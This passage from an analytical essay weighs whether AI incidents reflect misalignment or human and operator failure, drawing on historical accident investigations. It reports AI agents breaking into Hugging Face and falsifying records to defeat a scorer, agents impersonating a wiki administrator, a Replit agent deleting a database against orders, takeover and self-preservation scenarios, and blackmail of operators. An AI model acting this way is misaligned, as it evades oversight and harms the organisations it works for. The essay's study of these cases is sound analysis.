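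Khlaaf calls the word convenient for OpenAI because it suggests that the models have a will of their own, which makes them look unstoppable and excuses the company. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the attack. Nguyen and colleagues, who make a longer version of Khlaaf's argument, warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk helping the company defend itself. They would begin by asking who in management loosened the rules for some tests, who saw the alerts, and who let the work resume. They also note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Instead of "misalignment", they use the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be liable.

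This is good advice for an investigator. Nguyen and colleagues also say there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled, but OpenAI did not apply adequate controls, so the attack provided little evidence about whether such controls would have worked.

Others see the framing as advertising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that since 2019, when OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 as too risky to release, the company has stressed its models' dangers to imply that they are powerful. Newton calls it ridiculous to describe the attack as a marketing stunt, because OpenAI's models hacked a partner, the company didn't notice for days and the police became involved. He gives more weight to the idea that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubts that the gain would outweigh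 the risk of selling something it can't control.

Some critics of the word "misalignment" claim more than the evidence supports. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) writes that the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed, but OpenAI had meant them to work alone. He is right that the outside investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, so there is the least public evidence on the point most important to his argument.

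People who object to the word "rogue" can still be worried by the incidents it describes. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody says the word unhelpfully treats software as human, then describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. They posed as its administrator by creating an account with the same name, except that one Latin letter was replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody presents this and similar incidents as reasons for researchers' growing worry.

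Blaming people doesn't settle what governments should do. Nguyen and colleagues want stronger enforcement against OpenAI, while Townhall, a conservative site, uses the same human failures to argue against expanding government authority over AI. Nor does it settle how dangerous AI is, since people can be responsible for the harm a system causes even when the system itself is dangerous.

### The attack as a normal accident

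*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, puts less weight on individual fault. It borrows its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that even flawless management can't prevent every accident in a complex technological system. The commentary compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The incident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers, although a wider international network took until 2005 to develop. The commentary argues that the United States should now build similar institutions for AI agent incidents rather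 than ban whole categories of experiment.

This reading conflicts with Khlaaf's. If basic engineering would have prevented the attack, it was not the kind of accident that happens even under flawless management. Perrow's theory concerns systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so closely linked that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The attack fits the first condition, since few people would expect a store of software packages to become a message board. It doesn't fit the second, because OpenAI had weeks to intervene.

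The commentary also departs from Perrow, who thought that society might redesign or abandon technologies prone to such accidents. It argues that society learns from the accidents and can decide that they are a smaller burden than a redesign. That reasoning works for the Morris worm, which the commentary calls "cheap". It would be a poor guide to a technology whose first serious accident might be impossible to undo, and the question about misalignment is whether AI is such a technology.

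Safety engineers have an alternative that doesn't treat accidents as inevitable. They model people, organizations and software together as one control structure and look for places where control can fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this method to AI. An investigator who uses it doesn't have to choose between a human cause and a machine cause.

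### Two counterfactual tests

One way to check whether people or machines caused a harm is to ask whether it would still have happened with a careful operator using the same model, or with a different model in the same careless setting. The answers differ across three cases.

| Case | Same model, careful operator | Different model, same setting |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing fraud | No harm, because an honest operator would not attempt it | Harm likely, because any competent model can write the email |
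| The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database by a Replit agent | No harm, if test and live databases were separate | Unknown, but a model that obeyed the order to change nothing would not have deleted it |
| The Hugging Face attack | Probably no attack, given working isolation and prompt responses to alerts | Attack probably less likely with some models |

Phishing is the clearest case for the view that people cause the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to collect personal details from social media, choose an employee to target and write a convincing message. The criminal combines steps that are not malicious by themselves, and a model has no way to distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one. Replacing the model would change little, so the fraud is no evidence that the model is misaligned. Safeguards are most useful on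 the receiving end, such as an email provider's filters for suspicious messages.

In Lemkin's case, Replit later separated the two kinds of database, which supports the first answer. Nobody has published reruns of his session with other models, so the second answer remains conditional. But the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, and whether a model follows such instructions is a property of the model. The loss required both the agent's access and its disobedience.

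In another test, AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did. All six models had the same setting, so the choice of model made a difference, though the size of that difference is uncertain because the runs were not independent.

AISI's exercise also makes it harder to picture an operator careful enough to prevent these harms. AISI exists to test for dangers of this kind, yet its own agents acted against real people, and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations. Such an operator could exist, but three of the organizations best placed to be one failed within a few months of each other. P(not stopped) should reflect the operators that AI systems will actually have.

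Finding that people helped cause a harm doesn't rule out the model's behaviour as another cause, just as finding a gas leak after a house fire doesn't rule out a spark. If a change in either the people's actions or the model's behaviour would have prevented the harm, as seems likely in the deletion and the attack, then both caused it. People who want someone held liable can reasonably focus on the operator, but a forecast depends on whether operators will still be able to make up for what a model tends to do.

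### What more capable systems would change

Whether an AI system has feelings is irrelevant to predicting what it will do, however capable it becomes. A company's liability does not depend on the system's capability either, but liability loses some of its usefulness as a remedy as the possible damage grows. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that a large enough company with poor safety might destroy civilization as well as itself, in which case its eventual bankruptcy would do little good. They see this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

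The claim that a system only did what it was told becomes less reassuring as systems improve, because a more capable system can find more ways to satisfy an instruction, including ways its user would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse for helping with phishing, because a model that writes one email can't tell that it is part of a fraud, but an agent that runs the whole operation would have access to the stolen passwords.

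The engineering claim is the only one of the four that could contradict the fear of misalignment. If good controls keep working on more capable systems, misaligned systems may be common and still do little damage. The table uses invented figures to show what this depends on. It assumes that nine in ten operators are careful, that careful and careless operators each run the same number of systems, and that every system attempts the same harm.

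| Systems | P(not stopped), careful operator | P(not stopped), careless operator | Average | Share of harm from careless operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known controls work | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 85% |
| Systems often get past known controls | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 31% |

In the first row, careless operators are to blame for most of the harm, and bringing every operator up to the careful standard would remove about five-sixths of it. In the second row, the same improvement would still leave a fifth of the attempts succeeding. An investigator who looked only at past incidents could easily miss the change between the rows, because the careless operators' systems would still fail most often.

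Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls to keep pace if companies and governments invest enough. They point out that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if AI develops gradually. Their earlier essay called deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", to be handled during development and use, partly with the help of other AI systems.

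That confidence depended in part on a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which an AI raised charitable gifts by more than professional fundraisers did is weak evidence against this prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already made to such tests.

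The most informative incident would be one in which agents escaped even though the operator had the known controls in place and had tested and monitored them. No incident disclosed in 2026 clearly fits that description. If several did, the record would no longer support the view that careful engineering is enough. A long run of failed attempts by capable agents to get past such controls would support that view, but the evidence will be available only if operators look for failed attempts and publish them.

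## How blaming operators hid design faults in earlier technologies

After a plane crash or a radiation burn, the manufacturer or the authorities have often blamed the person at the controls. Later investigators have sometimes found that the design would have led almost anyone to make the same mistake. People who see AI misuse and accidents as warnings about misalignment can cite these cases against skeptics who blame careless users and companies. But sometimes the operator really did cause the accident, so the history is useful only if it also shows how investigators told the difference.

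### Pilots and drivers

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots would land safely and then retract the wheels on the runway when they had meant to raise the wing flaps. The Army Air Forces classed these crashes as pilot error. According to UX Magazine, the army had rushed the B-17 bomber into service in 1941, and when it couldn't find the cause of the accidents, it gave the problem to Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist who had just graduated from Yale.

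Chapanis found that the switches for the wheels and the flaps were almost identical and sat side by side. Crews of the C-47 transport plane, whose two controls worked differently, did not make the mistake of retracting their wheels on the ground. He put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, and pilots of the modified planes stopped making the mistake.

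In 1947, six years after the B-17 went into wartime service, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones extended this finding at an air force laboratory in Ohio. They studied 460 errors in using aircraft controls, gathered through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). In about half of them, a pilot had mistaken one control for another. The order of the throttle, propeller and fuel mixture levers varied between planes, so a pilot who changed planes could reach for the usual place and move the wrong one. Fitts and Jones concluded that better equipment could prevent many of the accidents that the authorities blamed on pilots.

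Accident boards asked who was at fault. For the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), a companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, Fitts's laboratory instead asked pilots to describe an error in detail, with the stated aim of designing better instruments. A collection of errors can't show how often pilots used the same controls correctly, so the contrast between the B-17 and the C-47 is better evidence that the layout was the cause. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) found that people make very similar control errors in cars and at computers, although the categories for misread instruments applied less well there.

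Until the mid-1960s, car makers and the safety organizations they supported attributed road deaths mainly to bad driving, or "the nut behind the wheel". Drivers did cause most crashes, but the cause of a crash can differ from the cause of the injury. In 1942 the crash researcher Hugh DeHaven showed that people could survive falls from great heights if whatever they landed on gave way and spread the force. A rigid steering column doesn't give way, and it concentrates the force on the driver's chest.

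The lawyer Ralph Nader made this kind of research famous in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologized to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, 24 years after DeHaven's study, and federal standards soon required seat belts and steering columns that absorb impact.

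American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. The rate was already falling before the act, and better roads, emergency care and drink-driving laws also contributed. Government tests in 1972, however, found that the Chevrolet Corvair, Nader's most famous target, handled no worse than comparable cars.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records. AECL didn't blame the operators. For most of a year it denied that the machine could have done any such thing, and others looked for the cause elsewhere:

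- In Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, a patient said the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Her doctor first attributed the redness to her disease or to a normal reaction. AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected could not occur.
- In Hamilton, Ontario, in July, AECL blamed a small switch, though it could not reproduce the failure. It replaced the switch design and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
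- In Yakima, Washington, after an overdose in December, AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage. The staff x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin.
- In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, AECL's engineers suggested an electric shock. The hospital's physicist recalled that they said they knew of no other overexposures, although AECL had investigated Hamilton and Marietta's patient had sued it.

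Three weeks later a second patient in Tyler received an overdose while the same operator was running the machine. Fritz Hager, the physicist, took the machine out of use and worked with her to repeat what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she finished the correction within that time, part of the program missed it. It then moved its equipment into position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays, which need a current about 100 times stronger. In X-ray treatment a metal target and filter stand between that beam and the patient, but in the electron position they were out of the way.

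The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. AECL's engineer at first reported that he couldn't reproduce it, but he succeeded after Hager explained how fast he had to type. By then, ten months had passed since the overdose in Marietta, and four more patients had received overdoses. A sixth patient received an overdose in January 1987 because of a different software fault. AECL's quality manager said that changes the company had planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented this overdose. In February, the US Food and Drug Administration told AECL to advise hospitals against routine use of the machine.

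One could have blamed the staff for the first Tyler accident. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator couldn't see or hear the patient. When she saw the message "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain, she pressed the key to continue. But her machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator had also learned in training that the many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

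AECL's older Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, heard about the Tyler accidents and found that the students' odd ways of correcting typing errors triggered the bug. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that stopped the beam. AECL had left some of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

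### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. That August, Soviet experts told a conference in Vienna that the cause was an improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they acknowledged weaknesses in the reactor but said that only flagrant violations could have turned them into a disaster. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its 1986 report on their account. The Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* quoted an IAEA analyst who said just before the conference that the accident "certainly was human error".

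The Soviet experts had not mentioned a fault in the control rods. A reactor shuts down in an emergency by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. At Chernobyl, a length of graphite hung below each rod. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the rod's channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so starting a shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor.

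Engineers had discovered the control rod problem in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The reactor's chief designer told other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he didn't. Some analysts outside the Soviet Union couldn't reproduce the power surge recorded at Chernobyl from the Soviet data, so they looked for a missing cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod problem in 1987. In 1991 a commission set up by the Soviet nuclear regulator rejected the official account. It cited a psychological study that had found Chernobyl's staff "no better, but no worse" than those at other plants. If typical operators could have this accident, replacing them would not have made the reactor safe.

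The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the view the group had given in its first report six years earlier. Several supposed violations had in fact been permitted. No rule had forbidden running the reactor at such low power, and the chief engineer had authorized switching off the emergency cooling. The operators did break a rule on how many rods to keep in the core. But the computer that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody had explained the rule's full importance for safety.

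The group still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged". When the operators couldn't reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot and continued. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, went further and attributed the accident entirely to the design. He had been the senior officer that night and had served four years in prison, so he had a strong interest in that conclusion. He later argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report was wrong about the state of the cooling water.

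Blaming the operators at Chernobyl delayed public understanding more than it delayed repairs. The Soviet authorities developed changes to similar reactors soon after the accident, while their experts were still defending the official account. The more harmful delay came in the three years before the accident, when the designers knew about the flaw in the control rods and did not fix it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

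In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. After the crash the company said that an existing checklist covered the problem, and it pointed to the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions. The US Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots of the checklist and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

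A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed 132 days after the first, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days. In April 2019, after Ethiopian investigators published data from the flight recorders, Boeing's chief executive acknowledged that MCAS had activated falsely in both accidents. A congressional committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds.

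The crews' actions still mattered. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same plane. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed. Indonesian investigators listed maintenance and crew performance among nine contributing factors. The first explanation was partly true, but it left thousands of flights relying on pilots to catch a fault that Boeing could have removed.

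### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Each pill held a large dose that it released over about 12 hours, but a person who crushed the pill could take the whole dose at once. As reports of addiction spread, Purdue said the problem was criminal abuse of a good medicine. In a 2001 email that Massachusetts later made public in a lawsuit, Richard Sackler, a senior executive, wrote of the abusers, "They are the culprits and the problem."

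Many people did abuse the drug, but Purdue had told doctors that it was less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, and some patients became addicted while following their prescriptions. Federal prosecutors obtained the company's internal documents, and in 2007, six years after Sackler's email, a Purdue company and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug. Purdue didn't introduce a harder-to-crush version until 2010.

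Changing a product's design is not always enough to prevent harm. Economists found that after the new OxyContin pill was introduced, heroin deaths rose faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common, because some users switched drugs. People did abuse OxyContin, but its marketing and the original pill's weakness also contributed to the harm. When a company describes a harm as misuse, as OpenAI has in one of the lawsuits over suicide, it may be right about the user, but that does not show that its product was sound.

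### When drivers had pressed the wrong pedal

In November 1986 the CBS television program *60 Minutes* reported that Audi 5000 cars were accelerating by themselves while drivers pressed the brake. It showed a car whose accelerator pedal moved on its own, but viewers did not learn that an expert witness had altered the car to make this happen. Audi said that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. Many owners were outraged, and the company looked like a manufacturer protecting itself.

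Audi was mostly right to blame drivers for sudden acceleration. In 1989 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a study of the problem in several makes of car. For the owners' account to be true, a fault had to open the throttle, disable the brakes at the same moment and leave no trace. No such fault was found, and the brakes could hold a car even at full throttle, so the investigators concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. By 1991, Audi's yearly US sales had fallen from about 74,000 cars to about 12,000.

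Even so, the investigators found that the design had contributed. A fault in the system that controlled the Audi's idle speed could cause a brief surge, which might startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal, and the pedals' position may have made that mistake more likely. Audi had begun fitting a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake. Like Chapanis's remedy, the lock made sense even though the drivers had made the mistake.

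Toyota's case was more mixed. After a fatal crash in California in 2009, in which a floor mat trapped the accelerator, the company recalled millions of cars for loose mats and sticking pedals. Critics suspected the electronic throttle. NASA engineers examined it for NHTSA and reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous acceleration, though NASA cautioned that this did not prove there was none. Recorders in most of the crashed cars that NHTSA examined showed that drivers had not braked, which suggested that they had pressed the wrong pedal.

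In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a crash after a software expert testified to flaws in its code. The verdict is weaker evidence than a reproduced fault, and nobody has publicly shown those flaws causing such a crash on the road. But in 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion and admitted that it had misled the public about the floor mats and pedals, so it had hidden real defects even though many drivers had also made mistakes.

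### Why blame reaches the operator first

An investigator who looks for human error after an accident will nearly always find some. If the chance of finding it is about the same whether or not the design was faulty, finding it provides almost no evidence about the design. Chernobyl's operators and the staff in Tyler had all done something they shouldn't have, but people in complicated workplaces do that on most days without anyone being hurt.

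Evidence of a design fault is harder to get, because the manufacturer usually holds it and each site sees only its own accident. Invented figures show how much it matters that sites see only their own accidents. Suppose the odds that a radiation machine has a dangerous fault start at 1 to 1,000. A clinic has a 30% chance of seeing an unexplained burn in a year if the machine has the fault, and a 0.3% chance if it doesn't.

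| Who is judging | What they know | Chance that the machine is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A physicist at one clinic | One burn at that clinic | About 9% |
| Someone who hears from all 11 clinics | Burns at 3 clinics, none at the other 8 | About 98% |

Each burn multiplies the odds by 100, and each clinic without a burn multiplies them by about 0.7. There were 11 Therac-25s, and three had burned patients by the end of 1985. The hospitals learned about each other's accidents mostly through personal contacts. At a meeting of users in 1986, AECL's representative said the company did not wish to spread rumors. American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A government study found that the FDA heard of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

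Pooling reports helps only if the reports are independent. After the Audi broadcast, drivers who had pressed the wrong pedal could easily blame the car, so a new complaint was almost as likely if the cars were sound as if they were faulty. Hundreds of such complaints were weaker evidence than one test of whether the brakes could stop the car.

Investigators also need independence from the manufacturer and access to its data. The IAEA's advisory group was independent in 1986, but it depended on what Soviet officials chose to present. It found their explanation plausible and later admitted that it had not tried to develop others. The table compares how each question was settled and how long the first explanation lasted.

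| Case | What settled the question | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit controls | Comparing planes and pooling 460 pilots' accounts | About 6 years |
| Car injuries | Crash research, a popular book and Senate hearings | Over 20 years |
| Therac-25 | A hospital physicist reproduced the fault | 10 months |
| Chernobyl | Outside modeling and a Soviet commission | 6 years |
| 737 MAX | A second crash and data from flight recorders | 5 months |
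| OxyContin | Prosecutors' access to company documents | About 6 years |
| Audi 5000 | Government tests, which supported the manufacturer | Over 2 years |

The two quickest corrections came when similar accidents happened close together and someone outside the company had detailed records or the machine itself. In both cases, waiting for a second accident did serious harm.

### Moral crumple zones

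Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named one version of this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This happens when people hold an operator responsible for an outcome the operator had limited control over. News coverage and the way a system divides up its work can produce this without anyone planning it.

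One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission found widespread problems of management and design, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and newspapers led with the operators' role.

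Elish is mainly concerned about a contradiction in how people design and regulate automation. Designers treat the software as more reliable than the person, but expect the person to take over at once when something goes wrong. Pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot lose practice, and may have only seconds to understand what it was doing. American rules still make the pilot responsible for the whole flight. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) describes such pilots as largely symbolic figures who take the blame. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it passes as long as it hands over control as specified, even if people are bad at taking over.

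She expected the same with self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Only the driver faced criminal charges, although the system had also failed. A person who must approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day could end up in the same position.

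Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't be. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, whose operators had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' pain. Months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer before the news spread. She doesn't claim that operators are innocent, and her concept can't by itself show whether an operator deserved blame, because it describes how blame moves. She studied perceptions of accidents, and says she was not offering new findings about their causes.

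Blaming the machine can also protect the company, which is why Khlaaf objects to the word "rogue". Blaming a careless user shifts blame away from both the company and the machine. Either way, the manufacturer's decisions before the accident get less attention.

### When the operator explanation was right

Blaming operators proved wrong, or badly incomplete, when ordinary people kept making the same mistake with one design but not another, or when investigators could reproduce the harm while using the machine normally. It was also unreliable when the manufacturer knew of a defect and kept quiet. In Audi's case, blaming the drivers proved largely right. Independent investigators looked for a fault that could have caused the accidents, tested the brakes, and found that only driver error explained what happened.

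These cases can't show how often operator blame is wrong. People remember Chernobyl and the Therac-25 partly because the verdicts changed. When a bus driver falls asleep and an inquiry confirms it, the case gets little attention. Someone who learned about accidents only from famous reversals would come to distrust even correct findings of operator error.

A design fault is not the same as misalignment. The Therac-25's software did not pursue any aim, and a skeptic can accept all of Leveson and Turner's findings as proof that poor engineering is dangerous. The history undermines the claim that we can learn nothing about a system from a harm if a user was careless, but it doesn't favor misalignment over bad engineering as the alternative explanation.

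The Therac-20's blown fuses do offer advocates one good example of a minor problem that was a warning. The same fault caused the two overdoses in Tyler, and the outcomes differed because the Therac-20 had more protections. A technician looking only at the fuses would have had no reason to expect deaths, and most blown fuses do not predict any. The fuses became informative once Borger found the cause and could check whether a machine with fewer protections shared it.

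## How advocates use present-day incidents, and their own doubts

Borger could treat the Therac-20's blown fuses as a warning because he had found the bug that both machines shared. Advocates who call an AI incident a warning about misalignment usually have no such bug to cite, so they make other arguments. Some say a prediction has come true, or something people called impossible has happened. Others say incidents are getting worse quickly, or developers can't manage even small problems. Several of these advocates doubt that incidents will teach the public the right lesson.

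### Predictions that came true

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, describes a company that trains a series of increasingly capable agents to finish long research tasks. Because training rewards success, the agents come to care about succeeding and treat honesty and the company's other rules as constraints. Fifteen months after the scenario came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gave much the same explanation for the attack.

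A forecast is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but only if people who disagreed expected something else. Reward hacking was already well known in 2025. In 2016 OpenAI had described a program that was supposed to win a boat race and instead went in circles collecting points. Even skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system can follow a command in a way nobody intended. This part of the scenario therefore provides only modest evidence.

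In the more distinctive part of the scenario, set in late 2027, an agent hides its aims from the company and secretly designs its successor to serve those aims. The agents in July 2026 came closer to this when they falsified records, but they did it to fool a scorer and discussed it openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read.

A successful prediction is also weak evidence unless we know how many others failed. Suppose a forecaster with a worthless theory makes 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one comes true is 88%, so someone who hears only about that one learns almost nothing about the theory. If 8 of the 20 came true, luck would be a poor explanation, because it would produce at least that many in only about one in 2,400 such lists.

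Some warnings have held up less well. Russell's 2019 claim that recommender systems had learned to make people more extreme is still supported only by simulations. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. They think both have since happened in tests and that the world mostly ignored them.

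### Events that people called impossible

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) called it "the kind of development once seen only in science fiction" in their Associated Press article, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. They described a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about the technology for years. Soares told the reporters that people should take the attack as a warning shot and stop making models smarter.

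A single attack is enough to refute the claim that AI agents would never attack a company without orders. But this attack doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will correct such behaviour in time, and it weakens that view only because OpenAI was slow to respond. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told the Associated Press that people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the skills a model uses to attack also help defenders.

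Resemblance to science fiction is a poor measure of danger. Machines in films usually escape because they want freedom or power, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test.

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the standard of proof keeps moving. They say that when an AI tries slightly harder to escape than the last one did, people don't treat it as news, and when a later AI tries more competently, people dismiss it as an old story. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The complaint is fair to the extent that skeptics have never said what would change their minds. Advocates should also name something that would make them less worried if it didn't happen.

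### Incidents that are getting worse

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in late August that it felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test to make it pass, or opened a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on general ways to defeat a scorer. Cotra saw a jump in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. She thought another jump of that size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden "rogue deployment" running inside an AI company.

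On 30 August, in response to readers' questions, she explained that she expects leading agents to be capable of setting up a rogue deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. She doesn't forecast a takeover by then. That would require the hidden agents to recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and stay in place while the company, and then governments and armed forces, came to depend on them.

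The 50% figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale that runs from test-editing to takeover. It also compares a typical case from the winter with the most extreme case of the summer. Suppose minor misbehaviour happens once in 100 runs, serious misbehaviour once in 10,000 and a severe incident once in a million. A company that goes from 10,000 runs to a million should expect its worst incident to go from serious to severe, even if its models haven't changed.

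More runs can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI found that cheating became more common as its models' training went on. That is evidence that the models became more inclined to cheat, but it doesn't show how fast the change will continue. Cotra herself listed five things she had got badly wrong before she investigated. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers. She took the corrections as grounds for more alarm, because the truth was worse each time. They are also a reason to be careful with first impressions of any incident.

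Researchers can test her forecast without waiting for a disaster, by giving agents the chance to set up a rogue deployment under controlled conditions. It is more important to measure whether agents can keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR thought agents in early 2026 were far from able to do this.

Russell made a similar argument at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he said that significant losses of control were already happening in cyberspace and could easily happen in financial markets. As an example, he said that "OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI. The company's disclosures describe only administrator control of one internal service. Russell also asked when someone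 should have known that the agents had got out. OpenAI's chronology suggests 26 May, when its staff saw an agent reaching the internet against the rules.

At the same summit, Russell described how a worse incident might unfold. In his scenario, as Mint reported it in *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks. When the government tries to switch them off, they take over the internet. Shutting down the internet would then cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps millions of lives, so the systems would be holding people to ransom.

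The scenario depends on AI systems resisting being switched off. In an interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell said they had been observed, and to some extent measured, to have "a very strong self-preservation instinct". Models have tried to blackmail their operators to avoid being modified, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that skeptics can dismiss such cases as rare, contrived or role play. Some of the agents in July ended their own runs to help others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong instinct. Russell's older argument is that even without such an instinct, a system trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards.

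### Small problems that developers can't fix

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. They argue that when a chatbot misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong. Their example is sycophancy, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after reports linked it to psychosis and suicide. They say nobody can do a proper failure analysis, because AIs are "grown and not crafted".

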